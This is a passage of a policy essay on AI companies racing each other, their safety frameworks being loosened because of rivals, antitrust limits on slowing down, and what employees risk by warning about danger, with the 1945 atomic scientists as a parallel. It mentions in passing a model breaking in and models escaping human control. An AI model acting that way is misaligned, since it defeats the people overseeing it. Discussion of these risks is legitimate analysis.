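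Surprisingly, the race turns out to be more dangerous when every team knows every other team's capabilities. The strongest team can then take only as many precautions as its lead allows, so when a rival is just behind, it has to drop nearly all of them to stay in front. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are can't adjust its precautions in this way.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that their model leaves out the possibility that teams have only rough information, feel differently about different rivals or adjust their choices over time. The model also has only one race with one winner, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In the model, precautions never help a team win customers, no government intervenes, and no employee can refuse an order or warn anyone.

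Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, call the earlier model static because its teams make one final choice. In their own model, two companies can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. When the more advanced company gets too far ahead of safety research, both face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. If it is intermediate, they may either race or pace themselves, much as in the assurance game. If it is high, the only equilibrium is for both to pace themselves. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the companies care only about their own profits, and note that pacing would be easier if they also cared about harm to others.

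In the newer model, information about rivals makes a slowdown easier to sustain, which is nearly the opposite of Armstrong's conclusion. A company that can hide its progress until release can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain from breaking out of a slowdown. Armstrong's teams can't react at all, so they can use information only to decide when to cut corners. The newer model is closer to how frontier companies behave, since they release AI models every few months and watch one another closely. Disclosing their internal progress would therefore probably help sustain a slowdown, although a company that discovered a rival just behind it would still be tempted to skip a test.

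### Safety commitments that depend on rivals

Competition affects what companies are willing to promise, as their own documents show. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out the tests and protections they plan to use as models become more dangerous. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) took competitors' models into account, explicitly or implicitly. Meta, for example, counts a model's risk as critical only if a particular catastrophe would not happen without that model.

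In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its 2023 *Preparedness Framework* that allows it to reduce its safeguards if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) contrasted the provision with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model above "medium risk".

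Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its use of some protections might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September, but Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still lets staff consider what else is publicly available when they judge whether a model is too open to misuse. According to the framework, if similar models have few protections, the extra risk from Google's own release "is likely low".

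Anthropic has made the largest change. Its first policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it added a broader clause, under which it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. In February 2026 the company dropped that commitment and divided its policy into plans it would carry out alone and recommendations for the whole industry. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that "heightened competition" was one reason.

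Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for changing its rule that have less to do with rivals. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it thought it might need government help to defend its models against the most capable foreign hackers. The company also wrote in its new policy that it had not yet had to choose between pausing and letting less careful developers take over. It changed the rule in anticipation of that choice.

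Anthropic's remaining commitment to delay would make sense in an assurance game. If the company has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay as needed until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. It made no firm promise for a close race in which one rival is careless or nobody can tell whether one is, though it said it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. Anthropic also expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Employees of rival companies could supply some of that information by saying publicly how good their employers' precautions are.

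### The China argument

Many people in the industry worry more about China than about a careless American rival. They argue that if American companies slow down, Chinese companies will take the lead, and that this would be worse than the risks of racing. The argument holds only if Chinese developers are close enough to overtake the Americans and would keep going while the Americans wait. A Chinese lead would also have to be bad enough to outweigh the extra risk of an accident from racing.

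The first condition depends on the length of the delay. If American companies were eight months ahead, a two-month pause for testing would shrink their lead by a quarter. Moving at half speed would use up the whole lead in sixteen months if Chinese companies continued at full speed. Axios reports that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, are closing the gap. But Chinese progress may depend partly on American progress, since developers who copy the leader will probably slow down somewhat when the leader does. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese actors who were replicating their technology.

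*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that people who favour racing treat the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma and overlook the chance that American racing will cause China to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers the possibility that losing control of a superhuman system would harm a country more than building one first could benefit it. Two governments that believed this could each prefer a moratorium out of self-interest, but each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

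The China argument gives an employee who fully accepts it good reason to oppose a long slowdown by American companies alone, but little reason to oppose negotiations over a slowdown that includes China.

### Antitrust law

Companies could escape a prisoner's dilemma through a binding agreement to slow down, but such an agreement might break the law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms, but they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. According to Lawfare, agreements to limit output are the standard example of what antitrust law forbids, and a pause could look like a detailed agreement among rivals about when to bring products to market.

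Safety might not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the society could not defend its rule by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI companies could argue that their case is different because of the scale of the danger, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

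Uncertainty about antitrust law may already discourage even modest cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only ones already public. It also cites an argument that antitrust concerns may limit joint work on unreleased systems. According to Semafor, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said in April 2026 that he was open to "creative solutions" but had to keep "cracking down on unlawful collaborations". Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver.

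Antitrust law gives AI companies a good reason not to agree privately to slow down, but it doesn't excuse them for opposing regulation. Any company can still slow down on its own, and Congress can order all of them to. Competitors may also generally lobby the government together, so asking for a law that slows everyone is much safer legally than making a private agreement.

### Testing the claim that someone else will do it

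Each of five AI companies could truthfully say that the other four would continue if it stopped, and by that reasoning all five would continue. Williams and colleagues compare this to a legal puzzle about a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can say that better protection at that mine alone would not have saved him, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

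A company that uses this defence should say how much danger it adds. In the payoff table, a second racing company raises the probability of catastrophe by only five percentage points, from 20% to 25%. If it raised the probability to 40%, and the loss from a catastrophe were greater than 40, a company would do better to slow even if its rival raced.

The strength of "someone else will do it" as a defence for releasing a risky model depends on the kind of harm. If a model that helps terrorists is already available, a second one adds little danger only if terrorists know about the first, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. The number of people who get bad medical advice probably rises with the number of users. The defence is much weaker when the risk is that a model escapes human control, because if each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping, the chance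 that at least one does is almost 2%.

If competition is all that stops a company from being careful, it should welcome rules that would also bind its rivals. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block unsafe releases. That is some evidence that Anthropic means what it says about competition, although those rules would not directly limit how fast a company trains its next model.

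Employees can ask their managers what evidence about a rival would lead the company to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written down part of an answer. If managers can't think of any such evidence, competition is probably not their main reason for carrying on.

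## What an employee risks by speaking: pay, career and colleagues

An employee who presses her company for caution bears most of the losses herself, while any extra safety benefits everyone. She may lose money, a visa, future jobs, access to the strongest models and the good opinion of her colleagues. Hardly anyone loses all of these, and some people gain by speaking.

### Pay and shares

Salary is probably the easiest loss to bear, because someone who can train frontier models can usually find another well-paid job. She would normally lose her unvested shares whether she resigned or was dismissed, and these are harder to replace because a new employer will offer its own shares at today's price.

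This matters most at a company that has grown quickly. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (2026) reports that the company's staff held about 1.8 billion options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, in this case $2.91 on average. They also held 1.1 billion in other share awards. At the listing price, the average option was worth about $80, which a rival employer could hardly match.

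Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, put the staff's combined holdings at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of 5,300 employees. The average is misleading because early employees hold so much of the total. Cameron's outside estimate is that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million, and that 600 of the early ones have more than $100 million. If so, nearly half the staff have less than $10 million. Former employees may also own some of the shares.

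Most of this wealth still depends on the share price. Fore reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and can sell another 35% after the company announces its 2026 results. Someone with $10 million in shares could make $1 million before tax that day, which is enough to live on for years without a job, but the other $9 million would shrink if the share price fell.

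OpenAI is still private, though *OpenAI斥资70亿美元回购员工股份，估值8520亿美元静待上市窗口* (赵颖) reports that it filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. Its staff have sold shares mostly through tender offers. In October 2025 they sold about $6.6 billion in shares to outside investors. *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Augment) reports that more than 600 current and former employees took part and that about 75 of them reached the limit of $30 million each. The others sold about $8 million each on average. In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion in shares from current and former staff. *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (金融界, 2026) reports that this deal valued the company at $852 billion, up from $500 billion ten months earlier.

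In a tender offer, the company decides who can sell shares, when and how many. Fortune (2025) described such sales as an important way for startups to keep talented staff, and reported that OpenAI's 2025 sale was open only to people who had spent at least two years there. A worried employee in her second year had an obvious reason to wait until she qualified. Former staff with two years' service could sell too, but people who have left still depend on the company to let them into the next sale. Until 2024, departing OpenAI staff who refused to promise not to criticise the company also risked losing their vested shares under its exit agreements.

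金融界 reports that Anthropic's staff sold less stock in a 2026 tender than the $5 billion to $6 billion investors wanted to buy, perhaps because they expected a better price after the listing. Those who kept their shares have more to gain if the company grows.

Once employees can sell their shares, they can more easily leave or risk dismissal. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo raised the possibility that many employees would leave, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* Shares probably discourage speaking out most while they are valuable on paper but the employee can't yet keep or sell them.

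### An illustrative sum

Suppose an employee earns a salary of $400,000 and has $3 million in vested shares and another $4 million that will vest evenly over the next two years. If she were dismissed, she would be out of work for three months and then find a job at the same salary, with $2 million in new shares over the same period. Dismissal would cost her $4 million in unvested shares and $100,000 in salary, minus the $2 million in new shares, for a net loss of $2.1 million. The probabilities below are invented.

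| What she does | Chance that she loses her job over it | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signs a letter that her chief executive also signs | 0.1% | $2,100 |
| Signs a letter that the company opposes | 2% | $42,000 |
| Publishes detailed criticism under her own name | 20% | $420,000 |
| Resigns in protest | 100% | $2.1 million |

The calculation leaves out missed promotions, legal fees and tax. Even so, her expected loss from signing a letter is small unless dismissal is quite likely, while her loss from resigning is very large. Someone who already had $30 million in vested shares would face the same expected losses but would care about them much less.

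Another $167,000 of her shares vests each month, so she has a financial reason to keep putting off speaking. She may still have that reason after two years, because companies often give employees new shares before the old ones have finished vesting.

She might also worry that a slowdown would lower the share price. A 20% drop would cost her $1.4 million of her $7 million in shares. But if her signature raised the chance of a slowdown by one in 100,000, her expected loss would be only $14. The share price therefore gives a junior employee almost no selfish reason to keep quiet. It gives a much stronger reason to a chief executive who can slow the company down, and it gives the employee's colleagues a reason to hope that her campaign fails.

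### Visas, future jobs and access

For a foreign employee, the worst consequence of losing a job may be having to leave the country. In the United States, someone on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after the job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave. If her employer was also sponsoring her for permanent residence, she may have to repeat part of that process. Signing a letter can therefore be much riskier for her than for a colleague with the same shares and opinions who doesn't need a visa.

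References matter more when a handful of companies offer most of the best jobs. A manager can damage a former employee's prospects just by speaking badly of her to a friend at another company. But these companies also compete fiercely for researchers. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI's priorities when he resigned in May 2024, and joined Anthropic the same month. Calling one company careless may make a researcher more attractive to its rivals, but a researcher who says that every company should stop has fewer potential employers.

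Anyone who leaves also loses access to unreleased models and very large amounts of computing power. Universities can rarely provide either. This is a particular problem for safety researchers, many of whom joined a frontier company because they needed to study the strongest models.

If an employee raises an alarm, managers can quietly move her to less sensitive work, where she keeps her job but loses access to inside information. She may therefore get only one chance to speak from current knowledge. That is a good reason to wait for strong evidence, though the evidence may arrive too late to be useful.

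Many companies also require staff to get permission before they speak to journalists about their work. Such a rule can protect real secrets, but an employee who wants to criticise the company must either ask it for permission or break the rule and give it a possible reason to dismiss her later.

Preparation makes some of these losses easier to bear. 80,000 Hours advised people considering work at an AI lab to save enough to cover six to twelve months of expenses and to avoid situations where they couldn't afford to leave. It also thought that people who are unusually sensitive to incentives and social pressure should probably not take such jobs.

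### Colleagues and the threshold model

Many employees care more about what their colleagues think than about a small chance of dismissal. Colleagues may feel that a public critic has insulted their work, given a rival something to use against them or spoken for them without asking. They may also lose money if she succeeds. A 10% fall from Anthropic's listing price would have cost its staff about $23 billion. But if most people at the company share her worries, they might admire her for speaking and think less of those who stayed silent.

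The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how such pressures can make a group's behaviour depend on one or two people. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will.

Suppose 100 staff all privately support a public letter, but each has a threshold, the number of other people who must sign first. One person's threshold is 0, the next person's is 1, and so on up to 99. The first person signs, which is enough for the second, and two signatures are enough for the third, until all 100 have signed.

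Now suppose that a manager warns the second person, who decides to wait for two signatures instead of one. The first person still signs, but everyone else needs to see at least two names, so the letter ends with one signature. A journalist would probably conclude that the company has one eccentric employee, although all 100 agree with the letter and 99 are as willing to sign as before. The letter would also end with one signature if the second person left the company.

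Anonymity can help by making it less dangerous to sign. Suppose it lowers everyone's threshold by 10, with a minimum of zero, and a trusted organiser publishes a running count of verified signatures. Eleven people will sign without waiting for anyone, and the rest will follow until all 100 have signed. But if staff find an anonymous signature only half as reassuring as a named one, the count stops at 21. Outsiders may also give anonymous signatures less weight.

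With conditional signatures, each person privately tells the organiser how many others must sign before she will let her name appear. The organiser publishes names only when there is a group large enough for everyone in it. In the example with the warned employee, all 100 names can appear together without anyone going first, because nobody asked for more than 99 others. But if the second person has left the company, everyone remaining who needs others to sign is one name short, and conditional signatures don't help unless something else makes a few people willing to sign with fewer others.

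Real people don't have exact thresholds, and they care who has signed as well as how many. A famous scientist's signature might sway them as much as 50 others. The model is still useful for thinking about retaliation, because a company that frightens one early speaker may silence many people it has never threatened.

### Evidence from corporate fraud

Economists have studied employees who expose fraud much more than employees who warn about uncertain dangers. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) used lawsuits and news reports to identify who first exposed frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% to 19% of the frauds that the companies did not uncover themselves, depending on the version of the paper. No other group, including auditors, exposed more.

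Those employees often suffered for speaking up. Of the 27 in the later version, 37% hid their identities. Among the 17 who were named, a very small sample, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or ended up with significantly different duties. They presumably spoke because they expected it to be worthwhile, so the employees who stayed silent might have fared even worse had they spoken.

Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, had far more data and reached a less bleak conclusion. They studied more than 5,000 lawsuits under the False Claims Act, an American law that lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the government and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. More than a third of the employee whistleblowers said the company had fired them, and about 16% reported harassment. Only 21% of cases involved no retaliation.

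The whistleblowers' later careers were usually not ruined. Dey and colleagues found professional profiles for 89 of them, and 52% of these had moved to an equivalent or better job, typically within about a year. They also used public records to compare up to 1,168 whistleblowers with similar colleagues at the same companies, and found that the whistleblowers' incomes were 7% to 9% lower over the following decade, or roughly $6,000 a year. They estimated each person's income from the median for their neighbourhood, so the figures would miss a pay cut that didn't lead the person to move house. A whistleblower could expect a reward of about $140,000 to set against the lost income.

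Rewards seem to make people more willing to speak. Dyck and his co-authors found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where rewards are available because the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare may differ from those industries in other ways, but Dey and colleagues had a better test. When appeals courts made the rewards more generous in some parts of the country, employees there filed 6.9% more lawsuits. The government spent longer investigating these cases and a larger share ended in settlements, so the extra lawsuits were probably not frivolous. Rewards may also deter fraud. Chicago Booth describes research by an economist named Lee, who found that companies exposed to state reward laws were about 7% less likely to commit accounting fraud.

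Holding shares or options may discourage employees from speaking. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) examined stock options granted to ordinary employees at companies that had misreported their finances (663 companies, according to CFO). While the misreporting went on, these companies granted options averaging 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at similar companies. The misreporting companies that granted more options were more likely to avoid accusations from whistleblowers. Call and colleagues concluded that the options discouraged staff from speaking because exposing the fraud would make the options less valuable.

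That conclusion is open to doubt. The sample includes only companies that faced legal action, so it leaves out any fraud that options kept completely hidden. A company with an inflated share price might also hand out options simply because employees want them. Sloan's *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* calls the evidence "largely circumstantial". CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) describes a later study that linked large share grants to closer scrutiny of a company's accounts by outside monitors. Frontier AI companies would pay in shares anyway to attract researchers, so large grants aren't evidence that they are trying to buy silence.

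Fraud also differs from a disputed risk in that it is illegal, documents can prove it, and the company has to hide it. By contrast, Anthropic told investors before its listing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. An employee who repeats that in public reveals nothing new, so she is much less likely to crash the share price than someone who reveals false accounts, and her employer has less reason to punish her. She also can't collect a share of recovered money, because no money is recovered.

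The fraud research is therefore a better guide to what happens when an employee reveals a hidden incident, such as a break-in by a model or a false statement about a safety test. It probably overstates the harm to an employee who signs a general letter about risk. It may understate what a well-paid AI researcher would lose along with her job, since a fall of $6,000 a year is small beside a few million dollars in unvested shares.

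### Dismissals at AI companies

In the best-known cases, employee and employer disagree about why the employee left, and sometimes about whether it was a dismissal at all.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team at Google, left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper about the dangers of large language models. Google wanted her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. She also criticised the company's record on diversity in an email to colleagues. Google said the paper had ignored relevant research, and said the company was accepting her resignation. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Two months later, Google dismissed her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, who had been searching her own emails for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had broken its rules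 by moving confidential documents out of the company.

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its team for controlling superhuman AI, in April 2024, reportedly for leaking, as Platformer noted. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a safety planning document with three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He also said he had annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about the company's weak security. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised were not the reason for his departure. Both accounts could be partly right, because a manager who already dislikes an employee may punish a breach they would forgive in someone else.

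In February 2025, Benjamin De Kraker resigned from xAI after publishing his ranking of AI models, which placed the company's forthcoming Grok 3 below some OpenAI models. By his account, xAI said the post contained confidential information and told him to delete it or lose his job. The post gave his opinion of the models' quality and had little to do with danger, but the case suggests how broadly a company can interpret confidentiality.

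*The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president who had opposed its plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. The newspaper said she was dismissed in January, after a male colleague accused her of sex discrimination. She called the accusation false. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

None of these accounts proves retaliation, and outsiders can seldom see the evidence that would settle the question. A handful of disputes among many thousands of employees also doesn't suggest that dismissal is common, though the true number could be higher because people who leave with a settlement often agree not to discuss it. An unresolved case may still frighten colleagues enough to keep them from speaking, because they can't tell whether following every rule would protect them.

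### Rewards for speaking

Speaking can also help a career. Aschenbrenner published a long essay about the future of AI two months after his dismissal became public, and then founded an investment fund that managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025. Gebru founded a research institute with several million dollars from charitable foundations. Their cases are a poor guide to what would happen to an unknown engineer, because both were already prominent and because people whose careers collapse after speaking attract less attention. But a critic can win an audience, a book contract or a job at a safety organisation that admires what she did.

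80,000 Hours thought that a job at a leading lab gives people skills, contacts and a respected name on their CV, all of which keep much of their value after they leave. Journalists and politicians may be more interested in a former insider's opinion than in the same opinion from a professor.

Companies can also benefit when employees speak about the dangers of AI. Researchers who worry about AI may prefer an employer that lets them say so, and a company that describes safety as its purpose may respect staff who talk about danger. Warnings that a product could transform the world can make it look more valuable to investors, and someone who says only that the next model will be astonishingly powerful may be helping to sell it. A shareholder's warning therefore deserves extra trust only if she asks for something that could cost her company money, such as a law that would delay its next model.

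### Fear and disagreement

Many employees may be silent because they don't want more caution, not because they fear the consequences of speaking. Researchers disagree about whether more caution is needed. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about the future, about 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress.

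The survey is limited evidence about frontier companies because most respondents didn't work at one, most people invited didn't reply, and the answers predate the models and break-ins of 2026. Signatures are more recent but harder to interpret. More than 1,200 people signed the July 2026 statement, and Trask counts about 26,000 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined, so no more than about one in twenty signed. The others may not have opened the email, or they may have disagreed with the wording, feared their managers or thought letters are useless.

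Surveys about ordinary wrongdoing suggest that fear explains much of employees' silence, but not all of it. In a 2011 survey of American workers described by CFA Institute, 65% of those who saw wrongdoing reported it, and 22% of those who reported it said they had suffered retaliation. Among those who kept quiet, 46% gave fear of retaliation as a reason. These figures cover only workers who saw something they considered wrong, so they leave out employees who think their company is behaving well.

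A poll that compared anonymous support with named support would be more informative. If 40% of a company's staff backed a proposal anonymously and 5% signed it by name, the 60% who didn't back it even in private may have disagreed or been undecided. Fear might explain why some of the 35% who backed it only anonymously didn't sign, but so might laziness or doubt that signing would help.

Even an anonymous poll couldn't fully separate employees' opinions from their incentives. People like to believe that their work is good, and someone whose savings, friendships and reputation depend on an AI company has more reasons to believe it. Her optimism would still be sincere, as would the alarm of a safety researcher whose career depends on the danger being real. People also choose their employers, so those most alarmed by frontier AI may never apply, and a company can end up with a fairly relaxed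 workforce without pressuring anyone to keep quiet.

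## Two earlier examples: atomic scientists in 1945 and Google staff in 2018

In July 1945, scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago were arguing about how the United States should use the atomic bomb they had helped to make. Their views survive in both a private poll and a signed petition. The laboratory was part of the Manhattan Project, a secret US Army programme run by General Leslie Groves. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, but by July 1945 Germany had surrendered and Japan was the only remaining target.

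### The Franck Report

On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson on atomic policy, decided that the army should bomb Japan as soon as possible and without warning. *The Franck Report* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017) describes how the physicist Arthur Compton brought the news to Chicago, where a group of scientists under James Franck formed their own committee. They finished their report on 11 June.

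In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) disclaimed any authority on national policy. They wrote because they knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". This is the simplest form of the argument that people who know of a danger have a duty to speak up.

The Franck Report argued that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years. British scientists already knew the basic physics, Russian scientists could retrace the work, and no country could control all the world's uranium. Having more bombs than anyone else wouldn't make America safe, because an enemy who feared being outgunned would be tempted to strike first, and American industry was concentrated in a few cities. The best protection was an international agreement backed by inspection. But other countries were unlikely to trust an American offer to abolish the bomb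 if America had just dropped one on Japan without warning. The report therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan still fought on, America could use the bomb with the approval of the United Nations and of its own public.

Franck and his colleagues also considered what America should do if international control was hopeless. They argued that an arms race would then begin as soon as the world learned that the bomb worked, so America should keep that secret for as long as possible to extend its lead. They made an exception if the public would not pay for more research without seeing a result. Their advice against a surprise attack therefore didn't depend on optimism about the Soviet Union.

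The atomic scientists guessed that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The forecast was accurate, but that doesn't show that a demonstration of the bomb would have prevented an arms race, because the Soviet programme was under way before Hiroshima and had help from spies.

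Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide wrongly told him that Stimson was away. Compton attached a critical cover note, and it is uncertain whether Stimson read the report. The question went instead to a panel of four scientists: Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico where the project designed the bomb. They replied on 16 June in the two-page *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). They wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", but they recommended first telling Russia, France and China that the weapon might soon be ready. On 21 June, according to a government history published by OSTI, the Interim Committee agreed with them about the bombing and concluded that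 President Truman should tell the Soviet Union only that America was preparing to use a new kind of weapon.

The panel added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. This was odd, because the panel had just given advice on a military problem. It shows how easily people can apply that objection only to colleagues they disagree with.

### The petition and the poll

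Leo Szilard, a physicist who had sat on Franck's committee, had already tried and failed to reach Truman through James Byrnes, the incoming Secretary of State. In July 1945 he sent colleagues at other sites an early version of a petition, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945). In his cover letter of 4 July, he pointed out that people were condemning ordinary Germans for failing to protest against the Nazis. The early version drew 59 signatures, and Szilard then softened it to win more support.

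*A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), in its final version, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Seventy people signed, including Szilard. Many were junior chemists and research assistants, but an assistant director of the laboratory and the physicist Eugene Wigner also signed. Of the seven members of Franck's committee, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson signed.

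Versions of the petition also went to the project's other sites. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, it spread quickly until the military stopped it on the grounds that it revealed the existence of a usable weapon. Edward Teller took it to Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Teller later said he was ashamed of having listened. *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2016) describes both episodes and what happened to the final text. Groves had insisted on official channels, so Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves did not send it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

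While the petition was circulating, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, to find out what the Chicago scientists thought. Section chiefs showed five options to members of their groups, who each put the number of their choice in an envelope. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reported 150 votes, from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the parts of the laboratory Daniels polled.

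| Option | Votes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use the bomb in whatever way would best bring a quick surrender at the lowest cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
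| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but don't use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep everything as secret as possible and don't use the bomb in this war | 3 | 2% |

Both sides can cite the result, depending on how they group the options. About 85% of voters rejected the first option, which was closest to what the government did. But 87% chose one of the first three, all of which allowed full military use eventually. The most popular option was also the vaguest. A "military demonstration in Japan" could mean bombing an empty island or a naval base, and a determined official could have argued that it included the bombing of Hiroshima.

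The poll suggests that more people at Chicago wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender than the 70 who signed the petition. Fear may explain some of the difference. But the petition was about surrender terms and the poll was about demonstrating the bomb, and a scientist could easily have wanted one without the other.

Signing had risks. On 4 July, Groves (1945) was already writing to Winston Churchill's science adviser to look for evidence against Szilard. He found nothing he could use, and Szilard was largely unharmed. The junior signatories had less protection. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, few of them could continue weapons work after the war, though some had moral objections and wouldn't have wanted to. Two later lists in the army's files mark signatories as "Important" or "Not Important" and often give the date they left the project. Gene Dannen,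 who transcribed Szilard's petition, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate, which is plausible but not proven by the lists themselves.

### Rotblat and the people who stayed

Joseph Rotblat had already left Los Alamos by then, sailing for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. In *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985), he recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Rotblat had joined the project to stop a Nazi victory. When he learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project, he saw no reason to stay.

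Rotblat also asked why others who had shared his motive didn't leave. The most common reason was scientific curiosity. They wanted to see whether their calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but were afraid of damaging their careers. He thought all of these people were a minority, and that most scientists on the project were content to let others decide how to use their work. His account depends on conversations he recalled forty years later, but it suggests that fear was not the only reason scientists stayed silent.

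In Hirschman's terms, Rotblat's departure was exit without voice, and it had almost no effect as a protest. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos had a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat easily disproved the accusation, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and his superior, James Chadwick, agreed to tell people that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues therefore never learned of the one example that might have made them ask whether they should leave too.

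Holdren writes in *Retrospective* that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the bomb project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not succeed in building a bomb. Rotblat moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from rival countries discussed disarmament. He shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation.

### What the scientists won after Hiroshima

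None of these efforts changed how America used the bomb in August 1945. The scientists had much more success after the war. In October 1945 Congress took up the May-Johnson bill, which the army supported. It would have given military officers a share in controlling atomic energy and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. Scientists at the four main project sites sent representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week, according to Garisto's article for the American Physical Society. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November.

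In December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a replacement bill that gave civilians control. Groves opposed it, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts, but Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* credits the scientists in particular with arguing that the first bill gave the military too much power. Their new organisation, the Federation of American Scientists, had nearly 2,500 members by 1948, according to FAS's *Our History*.

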